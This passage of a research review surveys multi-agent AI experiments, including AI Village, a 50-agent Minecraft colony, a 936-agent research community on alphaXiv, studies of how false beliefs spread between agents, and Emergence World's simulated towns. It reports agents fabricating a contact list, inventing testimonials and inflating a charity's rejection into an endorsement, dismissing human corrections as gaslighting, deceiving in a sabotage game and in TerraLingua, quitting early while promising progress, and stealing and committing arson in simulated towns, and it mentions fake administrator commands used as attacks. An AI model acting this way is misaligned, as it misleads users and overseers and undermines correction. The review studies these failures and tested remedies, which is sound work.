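Ash's 14 refusals of fake administrator commands have the same limitation. Even if the attempts had been independent and equally good attacks, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as about 19%, at the 95% confidence level. The attempts were variations on one idea by one person, so they are weaker evidence of resistance than 14 independent trials would be.

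The study also can't show which model is safer. Most of the severe failures involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but one of those agents, Ash, appears in about half of the sixteen cases. The Claude agents had a different owner, a different server and mostly different attackers. *ClawSafety* (2026) measures failure rates under controlled conditions. The people collecting its test data were guided by the case studies from *Agents of Chaos*.

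## Can groups of agents get work done together?

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly responded to people's requests. In other experiments, groups of agents have had a shared goal and organised the work themselves. These groups have raised money, built websites and published hundreds of research papers, but they have also spent a lot of time on plans, records and procedures. There is little evidence that a group does better than one good agent.

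### How AI Village works

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, started AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account for email and documents, and the agents share a group chat. Every one to four weeks, the organisers set a new goal, such as raising money for charity. Viewers can read the chat and each agent's reasoning and memory online.

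In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, describes how its agents work. Each session's prompt includes the current goal, recent chat messages and the agent's memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it has to decide what to add to its memory. When the file gets too long, the agent continues from a shorter version it writes itself, which may keep a decision without the reasons for it.

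By the end of 2025, the Village had 11 agents running four hours a day. In 2026 it grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day, or 216 agent-hours daily, compared with 8 at the start.

### What the Village achieved in 2025

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months for its organisers, a period in which 19 models worked on 16 goals. At first, anyone could write in the group chat. With the public's help, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco to perform a story the agents had written. The organisers closed the chat to the public partway through the next goal, a competition between online merchandise stores that made about $200 in sales. The agents later recruited 39 people for an experiment of their own design, built a web page to help people find benefits, and wrote newsletters, the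 most popular of which gained 98 subscribers in a week.

These results are real but modest for months of work. The experiment had no control condition, so it couldn't show much. The Village's viewers were often the agents' customers and readers, and an unknown agent would probably have had fewer of both. Technical problems stalled some goals. According to AI Digest's log of an attempt to create a popular daily puzzle game, the agents spent most of the first 11 days on deployment bugs and login trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and it may contain errors.

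The models from the end of the year were much better than those from the start. OpenAI's o3 often abandoned its goal to work on spreadsheets, and Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was misclicking, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 got through 15 matches, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through 8. Both had the same general set-up, so changes to the Village over the year don't explain the gap. But the gap is in pace, not chess skill, since the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that had used the chess program Stockfish to choose their moves.

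Each model had only one copy, with one set of memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. A copy without those memories might not have had this problem.

Tekofsky also reports that a single agent working alone on a Village goal was typically about as effective as the whole group, but mentions only a few such trials and gives no figures for them. If the result holds up, most of the extra agents added cost but little benefit. One reason may be that a weak agent can waste the time of strong ones, as when o3 invented a contact list and every agent lost more than eight hours to it. The review article *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites similar findings from elsewhere, in which teams of agents did worse than their best member.

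Working as a group did help in one Village contest, where agents had a week to play and win as many computer games as possible. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried. Tips about winnable games are easy to pass on because other agents can try the game and see their own scores rise.

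### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In October 2026, two research groups published a trial in which 50 agents had three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. The groups were Y Combinator Labs, which belongs to the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, an Argentine report, the agents could message one another, look up names in a directory and save plans in a shared space, but the researchers assigned them no roles.

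Berliner Zeitung reports that the agents cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Of the other 49 agents, 46 sent their first direct message to Ada, the agent at the top of the directory. Ada received 616 direct messages in all, an average of one every 18 seconds. It wrote a settlement plan and was soon deciding what to build, where to store things and who should do what, although no agent had proposed an election.

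When night fell, monsters came out, and 22 characters died before minute 20. Only 12 more died in the remaining 160 minutes, and dead characters came straight back to life, though without their equipment. Even so, after the third night Ada told the agents to stop digging and exploring far away and to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received a short, safe job. This was about an hour into the trial, if the game ran at its usual speed of 20 minutes a day.

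With so many agents indoors, food ran short. The agents responded by creating jobs. An agent called Ines, for example, had the job of recording who was hungry and which chest held which fish. Four agents spent eleven minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one wheat plant. Another agent, Bram, wrote to eleven colleagues asking for string to make a fishing rod, and finally killed a spider to get some. By then Bram was too hungry to walk to the water and gave the rod away.

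An agent named Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent, but a third agent picked it up and ate it. The colony held a review and ruled that food must go into chests labelled with the recipient's name. The word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

The agents sent about 5,900 messages but never built a thriving civilisation. This was a single run with one model. The researchers said the behaviour "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents" (Tom's Hardware, *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*), but that is only an impression. The researchers have released their code, so others can repeat the trial.

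The same researchers ran Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team defends its base and attacks the other's. Ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and the researchers found the GPT agents' strategies much more aggressive and elaborate. The colony's caution probably isn't a fixed trait of the model, because a smaller team with an opponent and a clear way to win behaved differently.

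### Why groups of agents over-organise

In a trial that Kozobarich describes, the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide how they made policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, even though they had incentives to make policy. They added more procedure even after warning one another about getting bogged down in it. Kozobarich doesn't say which models Hall used or how many times he ran the trial.

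Something similar happened faster in AI Village. The organisers gave the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and invited ideas for using it. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a launch across 24 time zones, while o3 planned a dashboard to analyse it all. The project failed because it had become too complicated.

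Each addition made some sense given the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, a list of locations needs some way to organise it, and a large collection of data could use a dashboard. But each agent was responding to the latest version of the plan, and none had the job of checking whether the whole plan was still feasible. The agents also praised one another's ideas as "brilliant", which is unlikely to have helped them cut any. Writing is also much faster for an agent than acting, since it can draft a rule in seconds but may need many clicks or a long walk to the river to carry it out.

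Records can pile up in the same way. According to Kozobarich, agents in the Village write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. In a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into finding donors, partly because the organisers had by then told them not to contact strangers.

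Agents also have trouble recognising when they have finished. In a game or a programming test, a score or a passed check can show that the task is done, but no event in Minecraft marks when a civilisation starts to thrive. An agent has to judge by something else, and a new rule or document looks like progress. A similar problem appeared in Project Sid, the 2024 Minecraft experiment. Üren (2025) reports in *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu* that some of its agents got stuck exchanging polite remarks or kept chasing unreachable goals until the developers added mechanisms to break the loops.

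The same problem can make agents stop too early. In the Village, when one agent announces it is wrapping up for the day, others tend to do the same. After a series of sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

Agents working alone can also stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave each agent six days and $3,000 to work on questions from unpublished conference papers. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, with more than half the money unspent, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

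A simpler explanation for Ada's rise is the order of the directory. All 50 agents ran on the same model and had the same directory, so if the model tends to start at the top of a list, nearly every agent will pick the same name. After the first wave of messages, Ada knew more about the colony than anyone else, so the others had good reason to keep writing. A group often benefits from having a coordinator, but this way of choosing one has nothing to do with ability, and Ada's order to stay indoors then affected the whole colony. Researchers could easily test the explanation by shuffling the directory for each agent. If the first messages still went to Ada, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the name.

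### A research community on alphaXiv

From August to November 2026, a much larger group of 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks doing research on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that people chose the broad themes, most of them in AI research, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents published 936 studies, typically one each, with code and data. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

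Agents reviewed one another's work and often corrected their own early claims in public. In the final week, one laboratory launched the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code as well as reading the paper, and found mistakes that AI reviewers with only the text had missed.

The organisers then had two AI judges compare 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without telling the judges which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a Russian report, gives the average scores out of 10:

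| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty looks small here but very large in another result from the same trial. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. If that is right, an average novelty score of 7.05 is generous. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small, freely available models and to make minor variations on existing tests.

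### How far to trust the AI judges

A judge that reads only the text can tell whether a paper describes a careful experiment, but not whether the code did what the paper says. The organisers found that agents often missed errors in code when evaluation relied on the text. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese report, says that when the organisers checked important criticisms by rerunning code and comparing data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. Soha's wording leaves unclear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either way, reading had given the wrong answer in about half of these cases. All 156 had drawn serious criticism, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all 936 papers were wrong.

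The judges may also like the way language models write. Removing the authors' names doesn't disguise a paper's style, and cautious wording could raise its score for matching claims to evidence. Human experts can react very differently to such prose. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the people who wrote the original conference papers graded the agents' attempts at the same questions. They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and one grader called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". One agent's own AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for a paper that the human experts rejected outright, and another AI tool had recommended accepting early drafts. This was only two papers, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that experts would rate a paper as highly as an AI judge that gave it a 9.

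People disagree so much about the novelty of research ideas that it is hard to say what the right score would be. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) asked three people and an AI judge to rate research ideas. It then measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the ideas in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. On a measure called global novelty, pairs of people agreed at only 0.14 on average, while the AI judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.50. The second figure is higher partly because averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, so it doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. But when people disagree this much, even a judge that captured everything they had in common would reach only about 0.58. The main weakness is therefore the lack of an agreed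 human standard, which a better AI judge wouldn't fix.

Ratings of a research idea can also change once someone carries it out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes earlier tests in which reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts turned the ideas into finished projects, the advantage disappeared.

### Why did the research community produce more than the colony?

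The two experiments differ in nearly every respect, so the comparison can only suggest explanations to test.

| | Minecraft colony | alphaXiv community |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 936 |
| Time | 3 hours | 12 weeks |
| Messages per agent | About 118 | About 10 |
| Task | One open-ended goal for everyone | Usually one study per agent |
| Checks on the result | None built in | Code and data that others could run |
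| Human direction | One sentence | Themes, models and budgets |

Writing a paper is a clearer task than building a civilisation, because an agent knows roughly what a finished paper looks like. *HydroMind* (2026), a study of AI research on rivers and rainfall, tested the effect of having an agent also decide in advance what would count as a result. The same model worked on the same four questions with three scaffolds. With a general scaffold, 30% of its claims failed when the researchers rechecked them. Adding specialist modelling tools reduced this to 20%. When the agent also had to write down acceptance criteria before seeing the final results, 5% failed. There were only 84 claims across the three scaffolds, so each percentage is based on a few dozen at most, and the experiment used one model working alone. The results suggest that clear criteria make work more reliable, but they don't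 show that such criteria would have helped the colony build more.

Agents can also build on one another's work more easily when they can check it. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), groups of agents that shared their papers improved faster on a set of maths problems than groups that worked in isolation. The models were older, but the task had a score, like the Village's gaming contest. The report on the Minecraft colony mentions swarms of a thousand agents that had recently solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, whose answers can also be checked.

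Human direction probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. The laboratories on alphaXiv reported their own level of involvement, and nobody has fully verified it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) had better records, with complete transcripts of people and agents running experiments together. More than one participant contributed to 59–68% of the error corrections, which shows that people and agents relied on one another. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many errors an agent would have caught alone.

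The simplest explanation may be that the research community had much less to coordinate. An agent on alphaXiv could finish its study even if every other agent stopped working, whereas the colonists shared one supply of food and took orders from one coordinator. The research agents sent about ten messages each in 12 weeks, although they also communicated through papers and reviews. If this explanation is right, the 936 papers mostly show what agents can do working separately, with some useful checking of each other's work.

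Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the colony and changing one condition at a time. They could give some colonies a measurable target, such as a certain amount of stored food, give others a person to correct their priorities, and give others a separate plot of land for each agent. They could also test the reverse on alphaXiv by asking 50 agents to write a single paper together.

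## How do false beliefs spread from agent to agent?

AI Village's agents each lost more than eight hours because they came to believe in a contact list that didn't exist. In June 2025, four agents were organising the event in San Francisco where people performed the agents' story, *Resonance*. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as a request to create a file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

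All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's help desk. The agents finally accepted that there had never been a list.

### From one invention to several memories

A false belief can start without any intention to deceive. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes a habit that may explain o3's list. When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it made up plausible placeholders, such as a name and password for a Twitter account, and later treated them as real. Tekofsky and the other organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The true number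 may be higher, because a summary could leave out such an intention, but many of the Village's false claims were probably mistakes.

The agent then states its invention as a fact, and the others go along with it. Tekofsky calls this "sycophantic agreement". In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a viewer of the Village asks whether agents built on instruction-following chatbots are too "gullible" around other agents, because they may take anything another agent says as an instruction. This could explain Sonnet's empty file, but a misunderstanding would explain it equally well.

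Next, several agents save the claim to their memories. According to AI Digest, the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them down as facts. A single chat message can then influence each agent for weeks.

The doubt can then disappear as an agent summarizes its memory. An agent might first write "o3 says it has a list of 93 contacts, but I haven't seen it". When its memory file gets too long, it shortens this to "o3 has the 93-person contact list", and later to "contact list: 93 people". Each change is a reasonable way to save space, but the last version gives the agent no reason to check whether the list exists. Kozobarich notes that agents often catch such errors within a session, because they can compare what they believe with the log of their actions, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left.

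Finally, an agent that does look for confirmation will find it, but all of it comes from o3. Two colleagues have the list in their notes, people have discussed it in the chat, and a file has the right name. The file is empty, but an agent could as easily conclude that the data was lost as that it never existed.

### What five reports are worth

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how the agents reached it. Suppose an agent thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so its odds are 1 to 1. Another agent then reports that the claim is true, and such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first agent should multiply its odds by four, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If five agents investigate independently and all report that the claim is true, the odds rise to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

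Now suppose that only one agent investigated and the other four repeated its report. They would have repeated it whether it was true or false, so their reports add no evidence and the odds are still 4 to 1.

Real groups are often somewhere in between. If each of the other four agents investigates half the time, with 80% accuracy, and otherwise repeats the first report, its chance of confirming the claim is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when it is false. Each of their confirmations multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, so five matching reports give odds of about 20 to 1. An agent that treated the reports as independent would overstate the odds by a factor of about 50.

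Counting copies of one report as independent reports matters most when the claim was unlikely to begin with. Suppose the odds start at 20 to 1 against a claim, and each independent report multiplies the odds in its favour by four. Five independent reports raise the odds to about 51 to 1 in favour, whereas five copies of one report leave them at 5 to 1 against.

Agents can share an error without copying one another if they run on the same model or consult the same source, as in Doug and Mira's circular check in *Agents of Chaos*.

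### A rejection that became an endorsement

In late 2025, the Village's agents had the goal of reducing global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built the tool for finding benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied. Different representatives wrote to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both explicitly declined. (Kozobarich mentions only one reply and thinks it was probably automated.)

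Sonnet 4.5 concluded from Heifer's polite refusal that Heifer must have reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had turned the tool down but had also "validated" it, which made the reply "social proof". The agents then exaggerated the claim over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded, though o3 had done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". According to Kozobarich, by the end of the campaign the agents were claiming that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

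Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and the whole file was in its prompt each time it wrote an email, so forgetting can't explain the error. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. The agent may have used whichever note made the better sales pitch.

The agents' next promotional campaign, for their daily puzzle game, suggests that copying was only part of the problem. No agent had started a misleading claim like Sonnet's this time, but the Claude agents still invented users and testimonials, in most cases after five to ten fairly accurate emails. Haiku claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game.

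Not every agent picked up the Heifer claim. GPT-5 sent seven emails and showed the same pattern as the Claude agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. This could be a difference between the models, but the Claude agents were only beginning to go wrong with the puzzle game after about seven emails.

### When people and logs contradict the group

In another Village incident that Kozobarich describes, agents imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting, an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. They had logs of themselves searching for the document and discussing whether it was real, but these weren't evidence that it existed.

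An agent later wrote a history of the Village that described the incident as a formative moment when agents chose to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements". Any agent that relies on this history will learn the false belief together with a reason to reject corrections. Kozobarich doesn't say how many agents saw the incident this way, and one agent's dramatic summary may exaggerate how much the others agreed.

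Agents can also abandon a true belief that they have good evidence for. The organisers once had them build a role-playing game, and each day every agent secretly rolled a virtual die. An agent that rolled a one was a saboteur and had to hide a reference to an egg in the game's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in a public progress update that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the message with its timestamp, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

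Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

It is unclear whether Sonnet believed its denial, because saboteurs were supposed to deceive the others, and AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* names Sonnet 4.5 as one of only two agents that managed it. The other agents' reaction is more informative, because they had a timestamped record and stopped relying on it when another agent contradicted it. But the game made them unusually suspicious. DeepSeek, for example, read GPT-5's untidy indentation as a secret pattern of the letters E and G, and the group voted GPT-5 out although its code contained no egg. Agents might trust their logs more in ordinary work.

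### A controlled test with planted errors

These incidents each happened once, so they can't show how often a group misleads an agent. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions. The paper named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

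Each model first answered the questions alone, then saw a conversation in which other agents all argued for the same plausible wrong answer. In one version, these agents had no particular roles. In the other, one introduced the error, one added invented details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

The researchers also tested memory by having the model answer either immediately after the conversation or from only a short summary of the conversation's conclusions. The main measure was the reality shift rate. Of the questions a model had answered correctly on its own, this is the share it got wrong after the group's influence. The table gives results for five of the models.

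| Model | Wrong answers when alone | Shift rate, group without roles | Same group, from a summary | Shift rate, group with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 67% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45% | 62% | 85% | 99% |

All 13 models gave up some correct answers, and assigning roles made the group more persuasive for nine of them. The largest Qwen3 model was about as easy to mislead as the smallest, so larger models were not always more resistant.

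For 12 of the 13 models, the shift rate was lower when they answered from a summary of the group without roles. This is surprising, because if compression removes doubt, a summary should strengthen the false belief. It may be because the models already knew many of the answers from training and could fall back on them when they no longer saw the persuasive conversation. The Village's agents had no such knowledge of whether o3 had a contact list, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that compression was harmful there.

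The corresponding figures for summaries of the group with roles can't be right. GPT-5 supposedly gave up only 1.67% of its correct answers but got 39.33% of all questions wrong. It had answered 17.63% wrongly on its own, so even if it got all of those wrong again, the total could be no higher than about 19%.

Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the group. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single confident agent without a role produced a shift rate of about 37%, about two-thirds of the roughly 56% that seven agents produced.

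When the agents had roles, the effect peaked at six agents. In groups of nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone, which the researchers attribute to suspicion of such a large, coordinated group. But size may not be the only explanation, because the order of speakers also changed. In groups of five to eight, the last speaker was the agent that doubted and then gave in, while in larger groups it was another agent that simply agreed.

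The experiment tests one step in the spread of a false belief, whether an agent accepts an error that all the agents around it support. It doesn't show how often agents reach such unanimity on their own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to mislead.

### Shared records and a false dawn

Agents that leave written records can influence others they never meet. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin studied such records in a simulated world where agents search for food, reproduce and die. Each run started with 20 agents, which could leave notes for others to read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, including one in which agents could write notes but not read them.

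Without readable notes, the agents formed smaller and more numerous communities, and showed less shared memory and less division of labour. But their populations survived longer, averaging 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671 in the standard version. An AI model labelled the social behaviour, so the survival figures are more reliable than the social ones.

In *TerraLingua*, on average, 41% of the agents in a community read a note from that community, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Errors in notes, and corrections to them, would therefore probably stay mostly within one community. The paper didn't measure how false beliefs spread, but it describes one deliberate falsehood. An agent wrote a note warning that food was scarce in the south, having reasoned that this would keep others away and leave its own path clear.

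Cognizant AI Lab's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) describes Haunted Hollow, a Halloween demonstration that the lab ran on the same software in October 2026. Its village had 16 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half were house owners with 14 candies each, and half were monsters with one each. Agents lost one unit of energy every time step, regained six by eating a candy, and became ghosts when they ran out of energy.

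During the night, several agents began to act as if Halloween were ending. Ebenezer, an accountant, announced that dawn was approaching and then that it had broken. Others said goodbye and posted final reflections, although nothing in the simulation had signalled a sunrise. Grendelyn, a monster with five units of energy and no candy, noted that energy no longer mattered because the night was almost over. She later became a ghost while other residents still had candy. The lab doesn't claim that the false belief about dawn was the only cause of her becoming a ghost.

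Several agents may have expected the story to end at dawn independently, without persuading one another. All 16 were copies of the same model playing characters in a story about a haunted night, and such stories conventionally end at dawn.

A single run of Haunted Hollow also illustrates how corrections get lost. Reverend Silas Crane, a house owner, wrote in a public log that a mummy called Amenhotep was a deceiver. The mummy posted a defence, and Silas publicly admitted that he had been unfair. But Ebenezer's sign still listed Amenhotep as refused, even though Ebenezer's own memory recorded giving him a candy. Residents could also rewrite any sign without leaving a trace of the old text, and one of them replaced Silas's criticism of her with a more flattering account.

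### Which remedies have been tested?

Xu and colleagues tested two sets of instructions meant to protect an agent from a mistaken group. The first, cognitive anchoring, tells the agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge and to justify any departure from it. For GPT-4o, this reduced the shift rate from 46% to 18% when the group had no roles, and from 56% to 17% when it did. The second, source scrutiny, tells the agent to look for persuasive tactics and to distrust agreement that seems too neat. It reduced the two rates to about 27% and 25%.

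They also trained a small Llama model on examples of resisting false claims. Its shift rate fell from 99.5% to 18.2%, but it also began rejecting good advice. Even when every other agent supported the right answer, it abandoned 38.5% of its own correct answers. Adding examples of accepting valid help reduced that figure to 1.1%, and the shift rate for false claims was 21.5%. Teaching agents only to be suspicious is therefore risky, as DeepSeek's reading of the indentation also suggests.

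Anchoring won't help with facts an agent can't know without checking, such as whether a colleague has a mailing list. The agent should look for direct evidence of these before it consults the group, for example by asking o3 for a few names from the list. None of these studies tested such a rule, and checking is not enough on its own. The agents looking for the contact list searched for four days without treating their failure as evidence that it didn't exist. If a search had a 90% chance of finding a real list, one failed search should change the odds that the list exists from 4 to 1 in favour to 2.5 to 1 against.

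Agents could also record the source of each claim and how certain it is, as in "o3 said this, and nobody has seen the file". A later agent could then recognise that five copies of a claim all came from one report. This proposal hasn't been tested directly, and it would work only if summaries kept the labels and agents used them. The Village's agents can now search its history, but according to Kozobarich it still hasn't become part of their practical memory. Giving agents more raw history may not help either. In *TerraLingua*, populations whose agents could see the last 20 time steps instead of one lasted less than half as long, though this was with one fairly small model.

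Kozobarich also suggests giving human corrections authority, so that agents don't treat them as one more opinion to weigh against the group's. This is untested too, and the scaffold would have to identify whose corrections count. Obeying every human would have caused different problems during the search for the contact list, because anyone could write in the Village's chat. Some visitors gave useful advice, but others encouraged the agents to look at cat pictures or promoted a "Liberation protocol".

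A correction also has to replace the false note in an agent's memory. During the sabotage game, the agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day, an organiser told the agents that the failure was real. They acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The organisers removed o3 from the Village because it had been spreading invented information for months. Removing o3 kept it from spreading more, but would not by itself have corrected any false information the other agents had already saved.

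## What did simulated towns show about different models?

Differences between AI Village's agents may come from their memories as much as from their models. Emergence World, built by the New York start-up Emergence AI, avoids this problem by giving ten copies of one model the same starting point as ten copies of another. The company has run two rounds.

In the first round, the models differed greatly in how often they used the tools for violence and theft. The round became known as a ranking, in which Claude's agents built a peaceful democracy and Grok's went on a crime spree and died out in four days. But the ranking also depends on what the company counted as a crime, which model versions it chose and how the agents got the energy they needed to survive.

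According to Verdict, Emergence AI builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses. It therefore has a commercial interest in concluding that models need extra safety software around them. However, it has released the prompts and logs from the first round, so outsiders can check many of its claims.

### How the towns work

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the company's simulation. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The town uses real weather and news from New York, and the agents can search the internet. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships.

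An agent's energy falls constantly, and its prompt includes a warning that it will die if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more at regular grant meetings, where agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves them. It can also ask others for credits or steal them.

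Agents have more than 120 tools. One steals all of a victim's credits, up to ten. Others let an agent punch someone or set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. All three acts are criminal according to the instructions, but the software carries them out anyway. Agents can also propose laws, which pass with 70% support and can change the constitution or remove an agent from the town.

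The instructions are inconsistent about violence. Agents have a need called influence, and the prompt suggests meeting it by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", with punching as the first example, but then adds that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, has the job of creating conflict, and its role description suggests physical confrontations as one way to do so.

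### The first round

The first round ran from late March to mid-April 2026, and the company published it in May. Five towns had the same ten characters, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four.

| Town | Model version | Survivors out of 10 | Recorded crimes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Full 15 days |
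| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 10 | 683 | Full 15 days |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 0 | 183 | About 4 days |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Up to 7 days |
| Mixed | All four | 3 | 352 | Full 15 days |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary. The company ran each set-up several times and says the overall outcome was consistent, but it published only one representative run per town, so readers can't see how much the numbers varied.

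The counts are not entirely consistent. Akkil and colleagues give 237 violations for the mixed town instead of 352. They also give both 28 and 56 as the number of arsons by Flora, one of that town's agents. Their log shows activity in the Grok town on six calendar dates, so "four days" is approximate.

The Grok and Gemini towns each had about 46 crimes a day, with 183 in four days in the Grok town and 683 in 15 days in the Gemini town. Gemini's agents broke the rules slightly more often per action, at 5.3% against 4.6% for Grok's. Most accounts still treat the Grok town as the most lawless. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), a Chinese report, describes more than a hundred physical attacks, six arsons and a burned police station there.

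The Grok agents didn't kill one another either. An agent can die only by running out of energy or being voted out, and all the Gemini agents survived even though their town had far more crime. Theft and arson may have contributed to the deaths indirectly, since an agent that has lost its credits can't recharge and one whose home is on fire may be unable to. But agents also have to earn credits to live, and GPT-5-mini's agents all died after committing only two crimes between them. Gizmodo reports that they proposed only two laws, and they voted on neither.

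The four single-model towns cover every combination of peaceful or violent and alive or dead. Survival in these towns measures how well agents manage their energy and is weak evidence of whether they follow rules.

### One role, two models

In the first day's logs, the same agent behaved very differently depending on the model. Flora, the resource strategist, has the same role in every town, which is to push for taxes and penalties that make doing nothing expensive. In the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others passed it. In the Grok town, Flora complained about "stagnant pitches" and "tax evaders", then stole Anchor's credits.

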